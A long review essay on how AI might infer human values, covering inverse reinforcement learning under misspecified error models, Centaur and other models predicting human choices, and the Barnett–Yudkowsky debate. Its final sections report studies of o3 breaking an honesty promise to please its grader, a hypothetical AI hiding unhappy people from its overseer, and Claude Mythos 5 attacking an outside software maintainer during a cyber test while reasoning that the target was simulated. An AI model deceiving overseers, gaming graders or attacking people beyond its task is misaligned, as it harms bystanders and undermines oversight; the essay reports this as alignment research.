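An AI can learn more about what someone values from a mistaken choice than from a rational one, if it knows which mistake they are making. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person could move towards one of two rewards but might fall into a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the AI can't tell from their choice which one is. An over-optimistic person goes for the larger reward, so an AI that knows about the optimism can tell which it is.

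### How accurate the error model must be

Nobody will ever have a perfect theory of human error, so it matters a lot whether an approximate one is good enough for inferring people's values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached two conclusions that seem to conflict.

Hong and colleagues first proved that a tiny error in an AI's model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the values it infers. Their proof applies to choices that vary continuously, such as how hard to press an accelerator. For any set of observed choices, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose values the AI infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They constructed such a person by changing the model's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. They consider this unlikely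 in practice, which seems right, since people's quirks don't depend on which actions an AI happens to record.

They then proved that the damage is limited if people's choices satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive to someone as the value of something rises, it must not become more attractive again as that value rises further. Under this condition, on average,

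squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/*c*) × error in the model of behaviour

where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the values. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but that some simple navigation problems violate it.

This result is reassuring when the model's errors are small, but the model's error about the snoozing woman is large. If she values exercise at 10 and sleep at 6, noisy rationality predicts that she will snooze on one morning in 257, because the odds against it are 4⁴ to 1, or 256 to 1. She actually snoozes on four mornings in five, so the limit is far too loose to be much use until somebody adds impatience to the model.

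Hong and colleagues also tested the idea in mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In the simulations, the error in the inferred values rose no faster than the error in the model. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the AI's model more like these players, its estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved. This is encouraging evidence from real human errors, but the AI only had to infer a single number, the position of the landing pad, and what someone wants from their mornings is harder to describe.

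### Which wrong assumptions an AI can survive

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which errors each standard model tolerates. An AI that assumes noisy rationality will still find the best course of action for anyone who, in every situation, chooses the best action more often than any other and has some chance of choosing each of the others. This tolerance is broad, which helps to explain why noisy rationality works so well in practice. It doesn't extend to an impatient snoozer, because her most frequent choice is the worse one.

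Ranking every course of action correctly is harder than finding the best one. To do it, the AI can be wrong only about how noisy the person's choices are. That mistake rescales the values the AI infers but leaves their order unchanged, as with the simpler robot that Milli and colleagues studied. An AI that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no errors.

None of the standard models gives reliable results if it assumes the wrong discount rate, which is the rate at which people give less weight to later rewards, or is wrong about what people's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that nearly correct assumptions don't guarantee nearly correct results. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

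Suppose, for example, that a reward function subtracts 990,000 units when someone enters a room and adds 1,000,000 units one step later. If the person values a reward one step away at 0.99 of its full amount, the two amounts cancel out and don't affect their behaviour. An AI that assumes the figure is 0.99 therefore can't rule out that the person has this reward function. If the actual figure is 0.991, the same function makes entering the room worth 1,000 units, which could outweigh everything else they care about.

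No sensible person would attribute such values to anyone, and an AI that considered only plausible reward functions might avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate agree that this could work, but point out that designers would have to be sure they hadn't excluded the true reward function. The theorem shows what can go wrong, but not how often it will. It also shows that a model of human error isn't enough to infer people's values without some assumptions about what those values are.

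Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues partly about how to measure error. Someone who very slightly prefers tea to coffee behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers coffee. Hong and colleagues count these two people's values as close because they measure the numerical distance between them, while Skalse and Abate adjust for the strength of the preferences and compare the rankings, which are opposite. The second measure matters more for a powerful AI, which would pursue even a slight preference as far as it could, although getting the preference wrong does little harm if it really is slight.

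### When people disagree with themselves

Even a perfect theory of people's mistakes is sometimes not enough to infer their values. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example similar to the snooze button. Someone can buy a gym membership (worth −1 to them), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). They divide the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *d*. Before they buy the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they buy it. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

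Skalse and Abate proved that an AI generally can't infer from the behaviour of people who discount in this way which policy is best for them, even if it knows exactly how they discount. It is also unclear what "best" means here, because the person who bought the gym membership wanted to exercise but no longer does once at the gym. The mathematics doesn't determine which preference the AI should serve. Most people would probably favour the earlier one, but someone who planned a career and then hates it every day might be wiser to follow the later one.

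Recent work has mostly relaxed particular assumptions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) aims to infer people's biases by accounting for what they pay attention to. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that people's behaviour stays the same over time, which could make inference easier in some cases. If the woman snoozes on 90% of mornings in January and 60% in June, the trend, which an average would hide, suggests that she is learning to do something she values.

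*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task. It proves that if a reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour, what the AI learns will carry over to new situations about as well as the expert's own behaviour does. This is useful when the expert is good at the task, but the snoozing woman behaves as if she prefers to sleep, so an AI using this method would infer that preference.

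## What language models have learned about human minds without being designed like them

Language models begin with a great deal of knowledge about people because they train on an enormous amount of human writing, whereas the programs that inferred rewards in mazes began with almost none. The models' builders did not copy a brain or supply a theory of cognition. If the models still turn out to know people well, that supports leaving the AI to discover facts about human minds.

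Researchers have compared models with people on the choices they make in experiments, the concepts they use and the moral judgements they reach. The evidence is best for choices and thinnest for moral judgements, which matter most for friendly AI.

### Predicting choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made over 10 million choices, and described each experiment in ordinary language to create a dataset called Psych-101. They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on this dataset to predict each choice from the instructions and what the participant had seen and done so far.

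The researchers held back 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

Centaur's predictions also held up in some experiments that differed from those in its training data. Psych-101 includes the two-step task, which researchers use to separate planning from habit, only with a story about spaceships. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the alternatives did when the story was about magic carpets. It also predicted answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although Binz and colleagues had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data.

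### Whether Centaur predicts people for the right reasons

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting the next choice is too easy a test. Suppose someone plays two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. People switch machines a few rounds later. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on most rounds, because it is given each real choice before it predicts the next. If the same model plays by itself, it will probably never switch.

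Centaur had some of this weakness. When it played by itself, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama predicted choices less accurately than Centaur but adapted more like a person. Centaur also made far more errors than people on a card-sorting test in which players must work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. This test was not in its training data.

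Researchers reached different conclusions about another slot-machine game, in which people explore more if they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing by itself, scored about as well as people and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues found that its choices did not depend on the number of remaining rounds the way people's do. The two groups used different measures, so both results may be correct.

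This weakness matters for friendly AI because an AI choosing between plans has to predict how people would behave for months in circumstances that each plan would create. It can't check its predictions against people's real choices at every step.

Another criticism is that Centaur might ignore the experiment and rely on patterns in the sequence of answers. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when given only the earlier answers. But it did best with the original text, so it made some use of the instructions.

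Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated this kind of test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models trained on the same data. They scored each model's accuracy so that 1 meant its normal performance and 0 meant random guessing:

| What the models could see | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
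| Vague placeholders, such as "some points", in place of what participants saw and won | −0.12 |
| Only the earlier choices | −0.26 |

The models depend little on the instructions, as Liu and Ding found, but heavily on what the participants saw and what happened to them. This mostly answers the criticism, at least for the smaller models. Oh and Gobet also found that this training has limits. All fourteen models they trained beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 new ones.

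A model can also use the right information without having human limits. Bowers and colleagues (2025) report in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. Sceptics interviewed by O'Grady (2025) in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* pointed to its superhuman reaction times and memory for digits. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) add in *Not Even Wrong* that no serious theory of cognition allows memories to become easier to recall over time, but Centaur could learn this pattern as readily as the human one, which it learned only because its data came from humans.

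### Better assistants, worse predictors

People mostly use language models that have been further trained as assistants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how this training affects the models' predictions of people, using Psych-201, a new dataset of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In almost every comparison, the assistant predicted people less well than the base model it was made from. The differences were small, but in one family of models they grew with each generation, even though the base models kept improving.

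The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that base models pick up human biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. An assistant might still be able to *describe* a bias that no longer affects its own answers. If so, thinking about a person first should help it predict their choices. But in *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning versions of two fairly small models predicted choices much worse than the base versions did. Larger models might do better.

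Further training doesn't have to make a model's predictions worse. It improved Centaur's, even on experiments Centaur had not seen. But developers would have to train for accurate predictions on purpose.

### Knowing one person

The smart pantry serves one owner, so it has to account for how that owner differs from other people. The Psych-201 researchers gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and similar details. This made almost no difference to the predictions, even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter.

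A person's earlier behaviour seems to be more useful. Asano and colleagues recruited 591 people in the United States, most of whom completed six of twelve tasks. The tasks included slot-machine games, gambles, classification problems and sharing money. The researchers trained a model, Cross-Centaur, to use someone's choices in one task to predict their choices in another. It predicted the choices of people it had not seen before better than Centaur did. This improvement depended on matching each person with their own earlier choices, so the model had learned something about individuals without starting from a theory of personality.

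### Sorting things into concepts

A model doesn't have to divide up the world as people do to predict their choices. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether language models group things as people do. They used classic experiments from the 1970s in which people had judged 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They took the internal representations of these words from more than 40 language models, grouped similar ones automatically, and compared the groups with the human categories.

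On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models typically scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, had one of the highest scores, 0.60, and did as well as models a hundred times larger. A system therefore doesn't need to be very capable to learn roughly where people draw the boundaries.

The models were much worse at judging which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin an excellent example of a bird and a bat a very poor one. For most models, the correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress concepts too aggressively and lose nuance that people keep. But these correlations come from representations of single words without context, and the models might make finer distinctions when they read a whole sentence.

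Agreement between language models and people about the boundaries of familiar categories is encouraging, but it doesn't show how a model would apply those categories to unusual cases such as the molecular smiley.

Other comparisons give similarly mixed results. In one common test, people see pictures of three objects and pick the odd one out. They often disagree, so even an ideal model could match only about 68% of their answers. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations from a Llama model predicted these answers better than older word representations did, but fell short of that limit. The model had learned from text alone, and some of its differences from people involved the objects' visual features.

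Models also seem to mix up kinds of knowledge that people keep apart. People know that "chair" has no opposite. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) found that language models asked for one tended to offer an associated word, such as "table".

The gap is wider for abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that people and models give for them. People mentioned feelings and inner states more often, while models relied more on verbal associations. The best model's pattern correlated with the human one at about 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97 set by how much people agree with each other. Many of the things people value, such as freedom and friendship, are abstract, so this result is a reason to doubt that models already have the right concepts.

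### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason to expect different minds to share concepts. A bottle of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room can predict most of what the bottle will do from its volume, its temperature and the amount of air. The other details mostly cancel out before they affect anything far away. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most of the physical world can be summarised like this, that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that many different learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

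This goes further than Sotala's suggestion that a given task may have one best way to organise information, because it gives a physical reason why the best way would be the same for many tasks. If it is true and human values are among these summaries, a capable AI would form the right concept of them whether or not its design resembled a brain. Designers would still have to make the AI pursue that concept.

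The hypothesis predicts the agreement about birds and furniture. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because the models learned from text in which people had already sorted the world into birds and furniture. A learner that had never encountered human language, labels or choices would be a much better test, because if it still separated birds from bats, it could not have copied the distinction from anyone.

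*The Grounding Gap* also found that models from different companies resembled each other much more than they resembled people. This could mean that learners do settle on shared concepts but people's abstract concepts aren't among them, which would count against the part of the hypothesis that matters most for friendly AI. Or the models may resemble each other because they trained on similar text with similar methods. Wentworth's argument is most convincing for physical objects. Temperature directly affects what happens across the room, while the meaning of "dignity" affects it only through what people do about it.

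### Moral judgements

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a driverless car should save if it couldn't save everyone. They report that Centaur captured people's choices well, although its training data included no experiment of this kind. Smaller models and models without the extra training were less consistent across this and the other new tasks.

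Good predictions overall can hide failures in particular places. Answers to the Moral Machine varied between cultures. In many East Asian countries, for instance, people had a weaker preference for saving the young over the old. A model could still do well on average by applying the most common pattern to everyone. Centaur runs this risk because, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge, its training data came disproportionately from people in rich, Western, educated societies. Telling a model someone's nationality may not correct this, since personal details hardly improved predictions in the Psych-201 tests.

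Differences between individuals are also hard to predict when other people's interests are involved. Three of the tasks in *Cross-Centaur* were about sharing money, contributing to a common fund and responding to unfair offers. Knowing someone's choices in another task should help predict their choices in these if fairness is a stable part of their character. Cross-Centaur gave people's actual choices a probability 8–11% higher than the best off-the-shelf model did in slot-machine games, but only 1–2% higher in these social tasks.

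Models' own answers vary much less than people's. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name one example of a category, such as an occupation, and compared their answers with people's in 14 categories. On average, 75% of models gave the most popular model answer, while 34% of people gave the most popular human answer. The two groups had the same favourite in five of these categories, yet 92% of the models' answers were ones that some person had also given. This uniformity is harmless when models name occupations, but an AI that treated moral questions the same way would give each one a single, recognisably human answer and overlook the people who disagree.

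Even a model that perfectly predicted every culture's answers to quick dilemmas about cars would have learned only what people say now. Those answers are weak evidence of how people's opinions would change on reflection.

### Copying what people produce

These results support part of Yudkowsky's position. A system can predict people well without copying the brain's machinery, and in familiar experiments it can do better than theories that psychologists built for the purpose. Centaur's superhuman memory for digits suggests that whatever it does inside is not much like human thinking. (Its internal activity did become somewhat better at predicting brain scans after its training on human choices, so the resemblance isn't zero.)

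But the models did learn by imitating what people wrote and chose, and they take on human faults along with human knowledge. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) trace many biases in machine learning systems to the people who produced their data. Language models also need a very large amount of data from people.

Language models also benefit from psychological theory that other people supplied, even though the models' designers did not have to understand it. Psychologists designed the experiments in Psych-101 to separate particular mental processes, such as exploring and exploiting, or planning and habit. A model trained on these experiments draws on decades of thought about which situations reveal something about the mind. General training data also includes a lot of writing about psychology, so language models learn from explanations of overconfidence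 as well as examples of it.

The evidence therefore shows that an AI can predict people in familiar situations without copying how the human mind works. But every model tested here learned by imitating human output, so whether that imitation is necessary remains open. A very capable AI might learn as much by watching people and experimenting, without imitating them, but nobody has tried this on a comparable scale.

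### From predicting people to explaining them

Oh and Gobet recommend using their models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all. If a model predicts choices that an existing theory gets wrong, psychologists know where the theory needs work. Oh and Gobet do not regard the models themselves as theories of cognition, because the models do not specify a mechanism that produces a choice.

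Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, automated this kind of work. They studied how people choose between two products with up to five ratings each, some more reliable than others. Their system started with two simple theories. In one, people follow the most reliable rating on which the products differ. In the other, they choose the product that wins on more ratings. Language models designed experiments to tell the theories apart, Centaur simulated the human participants' choices, and the system then rewrote whichever theory had done worse. It repeated this cycle 25 times.

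In the best theory it produced, people check the ratings in order of reliability and may stop at one that strongly favours a product. If no single rating is decisive, they weigh them all together. The researchers tested this theory on ten experiments with real people. The theory's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the starting theories. The error was 0.018 for theories that the same system had developed using real participants, but it had derived those theories from the same ten experiments.

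A machine can therefore turn a good predictor into an explanation, with people checking the result at the end. Jagadish and colleagues caution that this worked on a task close to Centaur's training data. They warn that on less similar tasks, errors in the simulated answers could produce a theory of Centaur instead of people. Judging whether stopping early is a mistake or a sensible way to save effort also requires a normative assumption, which the explanation doesn't provide.

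The five positions differ in whether they need prediction, explanation or knowledge of the brain's mechanisms:

| Position | What it needs to know about people |
|---|---|
| Give human values to an AI unlike a brain | Predictions of how people would judge new cases, and an explanation of which judgements to trust |
| Build on the brain | Mechanisms, such as how neurons change or which circuits produce kindness |
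| Study human valuation first | An explanation of how values and errors combine to produce choices |
| Let the AI learn about people | An explanation for Dewey's and Hadfield-Menell's designs, but only predictions for Christiano's |
| Protect people's choices | Mostly predictions, plus some explanation to recognise manipulation |

Centaur and its successors help most when prediction is enough, as it was for Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant. They help much less with brain-based designs, because Centaur can match someone's choices without showing which brain circuits produced them. For researchers who want to study valuation first, these models are mainly a faster way to generate and test theories.

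Models trained on Psych-101 already struggle with psychology experiments they haven't seen before. Christiano's design seems to benefit most from what language models have learned about people, but it would require predicting centuries of human thought with an unlimited computer, a situation far less ordinary than those experiments.

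## Whether an AI that knows what people value will protect it

An AI that predicted human judgement perfectly would protect what people value only if it acted on its predictions. Some critics of friendly AI think this step needs no special effort, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what its makers wanted.

Foresight Institute's 2009 blog post *Do we need Friendly AI?* compares AI with government. The founders of the United States wanted a system that would promote the general welfare, but in effect they built a machine for maximising votes. The post attributes this to incompetent design, since the people inside the system may care a great deal about everyone's welfare. Someone who wants a good future but builds a paperclip maximiser has made the same kind of mistake. The post therefore recommends that designers work on competence, and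 build machines that understand what people want and avoid areas where they can't foresee the effects of their actions.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made the stronger claim that an AI confused enough to put everyone on a dopamine drip would never become powerful.

The Foresight post comes close to an answer when it describes the paperclip maximiser as a machine that understands human motives well enough to manipulate everyone but has no suitable goals. Yudkowsky fears exactly this, and if ability and aims are independent, understanding people better won't fix it. A commenter also asked how anyone would know that a machine had understood them. Testing it on real people would be dangerous, and if it were tested in a simulation, a machine more intelligent than its testers might realise that. By 2026 this had become a practical problem for people who test AI.

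### Understanding that comes too late

Rob Bensinger, a writer who has worked at Yudkowsky's institute, replied to Loosemore in a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He accepts that a superintelligence would understand a request to be friendly, perhaps better than the person making it.

First, programmers set the goals of a young AI before it understands much, and it will judge any later change to itself by those goals. By the time it understands what the programmers meant, it has no reason to change its goals to match. They could tell the young AI to adopt friendly goals as soon as it understands what friendliness is, but they would have to write that instruction in terms it could already use. If their description of friendliness was slightly wrong, the AI would follow it and adopt the wrong goals.

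A reader asked how an AI could become superhuman if it didn't care about avoiding mistakes, such as an autocorrect program replacing a harmless word with a rude one. Another reader answered that "mistake" can mean either a false belief or behaviour the makers didn't intend. For example, a program meant to hit tennis balls might use Newton's laws to predict every ball's path perfectly, yet move the racket out of the way because somebody wrote one instruction the wrong way round. A machine that improves itself has to get rid of false beliefs because they get in the way of any goal, but it has no similar reason to get rid of behaviour that only its makers regard as a mistake.

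Bensinger also expected AI to become capable before it became friendly, because more people work on capability, it helps with nearly every goal, and mistakes in it have consequences that help correct them. A program that misjudges a ball's path will miss the ball, but misjudging an ethical dilemma has no consequence that reveals the mistake as reliably.

The second part of the reply is about the instruction "do what I mean". Suppose someone asks a household robot to clear out the fridge before the guests arrive. They don't want it to throw away the birthday cake, but the robot can only work that out if it knows something about what people value. Bensinger suspected that no single method would extract the meaning of every request, and that a general solution might have to include a theory of how human values work. Telling an AI to do what people mean would then be at least as hard as telling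 it what they value.

Later evidence has weakened this second part. Language models usually handle requests like the one about the fridge, even though nobody first worked out how meaning or valuing works. This also weakens the argument about timing, because these models understood ordinary requests while people could still easily retrain them. But someone still has to connect an AI's goals to its understanding of what people value.

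### Aiming a goal at the right thing

Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, calls this difficulty "the pointers problem". In *The Pointers Problem*, he imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. One world has a genocide in a remote country, but the person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as highly as the others. In another, they see news reports of mass graves and rank it low. The AI may conclude that they want atrocities kept out of the news.

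In a hypothetical case, an AI can choose between two plans that affect 100 people. The first makes 95 of them happy, and the AI reports this honestly to a person. The second makes 60 happy, and the AI hides the other 40 so that the person believes all 100 are happy. An AI that aims to make people happy will choose the first plan, while one that aims to maximize the person's estimate of how many are happy will choose the second. Observing what the person approves of won't distinguish these goals unless the person sometimes discovers that a report was false.

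People mostly care about things they infer rather than observe, such as whether a stranger's smile is sincere. Statisticians call these latent variables. They are part of a person's model of the world, and the AI has a different model. To give the AI the right goal, designers need to know which part of its model, if any, corresponds to what the person cares about. For example, an AI may represent both "the owner is well" and "the owner says they are well", which will usually agree.

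Sometimes nothing in an AI's model of the world corresponds to what a person values. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy if there are no ghosts. If the AI uses the person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions. If it uses its own, that model may not contain what the person cares about. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't help much, because the actions may not fit into their model either. For example, a premodern thinker could not have said much about genetic engineering.

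Wentworth thinks that at least some pointers must be possible, since even an alien could work out what people mean by "tree". If human values are like trees, aiming a goal at them may be fairly easy. For values about things that don't exist, such as ghosts, one commenter suggested that designers shouldn't impose a solution. People often discover that something they cared about doesn't exist, and they have ways of coping that they would endorse on reflection, which an AI could learn. This seems sensible, but the AI would then depend on a prediction of what people would endorse on reflection, which is very hard to check.

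### Whether language models refute the older argument

In 2023 the dispute turned to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that it should make Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares more optimistic. Barnett separated three achievements:

- An AI understands what people value, somewhere inside it.
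- People have an explicit function they can consult, which gives a sound verdict on any outcome they describe.
- An AI cares about making that verdict favourable.

Barnett agreed that Yudkowsky's institute had always expected the first to be easy and the third to be hard, but he recalled that it had also expected the second to be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it fairly realistic for fictional AI. GPT-4, by contrast, answers most ethical questions sensibly, and Barnett thought it was on the way to judging outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those outcomes, or that making AI safe was easy.

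Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared good predictions to smooth ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which are useful, but the lack of them was never the main obstacle. Barnett answered that this missed the point because he was talking about a function people can consult, not hidden knowledge.

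Other participants tried to identify what the two sides disagreed about. One suggested that a short program could now point to human values by asking GPT-4 what is good. Another replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. A third thought that Barnett used "human values" to mean roughly what people say when asked, while Yudkowsky meant what they would conclude after long reflection. Barnett had partly anticipated this objection. He noted that Yudkowsky himself has written that the urgent task is to build an AI that doesn't kill everyone, and argued that a function with ordinary human judgement should be good enough to rule that out.

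A function that rates plans by human values might be safe for a person to consult but unsafe for an AI to maximise. Suppose one plan in every 10,000 is terrible but the function rates it as acceptable. Someone who uses the function to check ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a plan. An AI that searches a million plans will find about 100 of them, and will favour them if the function rates them highly.

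Barnett seems mostly right about the historical question, which is easier to settle. *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay about the smiles, says the real problem is communication, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the only difficulty was ever getting an AI to care about what people value. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about communicating with an AI early in its development, while people could still shape its goals. But language models have made that easier too. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach GPT-4's command of language before it could match humans in general science.

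A year later, Barnett stood by the argument but regretted his careless wording, which had led many readers to think he was accusing the institute of expecting stupid machines. He restated his main point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as people intend, whereas around 2015 many people expected AI to pursue a flawed goal rigidly and literally. Yudkowsky added a note to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", an old parable about a genie, and now says the parable is about how much information human values contain. One reviewer of the dispute found it implausible that the parable was never about AI.

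Some participants also questioned the distinction between predicting preferences and having them. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts what people want, when it also does what they want. Another was willing to grant that current models care about people's preferences, but asked whether they would still care when they had other goals, met unfamiliar situations or worked on a task for a long time. Researchers have since begun to test this.

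### Pleasing the grader

Yudkowsky suggested early on that an AI might learn to care about the things humans approve of instead of what they value. In the comments on *Magical Categories*, he told Shane Legg that an AI that was not yet powerful would naturally form this category, which includes bribes and deception as well as good deeds.

A modern version of this worry concerns the grader, the automated process that scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to get a high score from the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, then observed how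 each copy behaved. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They put the claims in training documents because a capable model that read them in its instructions might not believe them, or might recognise a test.

They applied this to successive stages of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

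| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. At the late stage, the model was very honest if it thought the grader wanted honesty, so it was clearly able to keep a promise. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers on trivial matters of style, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. Their behaviour changed little over the run when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader.

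This is good evidence for Bensinger's general point. The documents described what the models' developers wanted, and more training made the models more willing to do something else. However, the models were unfinished and had not yet had safety training. Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training would be enough. When developers train a model against misbehavior, it may only learn that a particular grader disapproves of that behavior in a particular situation.

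### Knowing the harm when asked

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows something similar in a finished model. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

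While doing this, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. It might simply have been mistaken, in which case better knowledge would have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the episode with simulated tools. They stopped the run just before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, each time adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

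After about four edits adding evidence of harm, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. When they then added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

The result complicates the idea of a genie that knows but doesn't care. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer wasn't real. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning, and every instance they found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. Less capable Claude models did this less often,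 so a lack of ability doesn't explain it. The researchers call it motivated reasoning and suspect that training that favours finishing tasks causes it, though their evidence is indirect. Anthropic reached a similar view of its models' conduct in several incidents, and names biased reasoning and recklessness as the two recurring faults.

If this is right, an AI's knowledge may not stay separate from its goals in practice. The model could reach the correct answer when it was only asked a question, but it reached a more convenient one when the correct answer would have stopped its work. People do this too, but a person who helps an AI learn about human values will mostly see its answers to questions, so they may miss it.

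Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. They also ran eight models through 100 new simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to carry out an attack on an outsider:

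| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
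| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, mostly because it predicted that it would fail, so a more capable model with the same disposition might attempt one. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its output described the responses it was getting as fabricated. All these findings rely heavily on models' written accounts of their own reasoning, which may be inaccurate.

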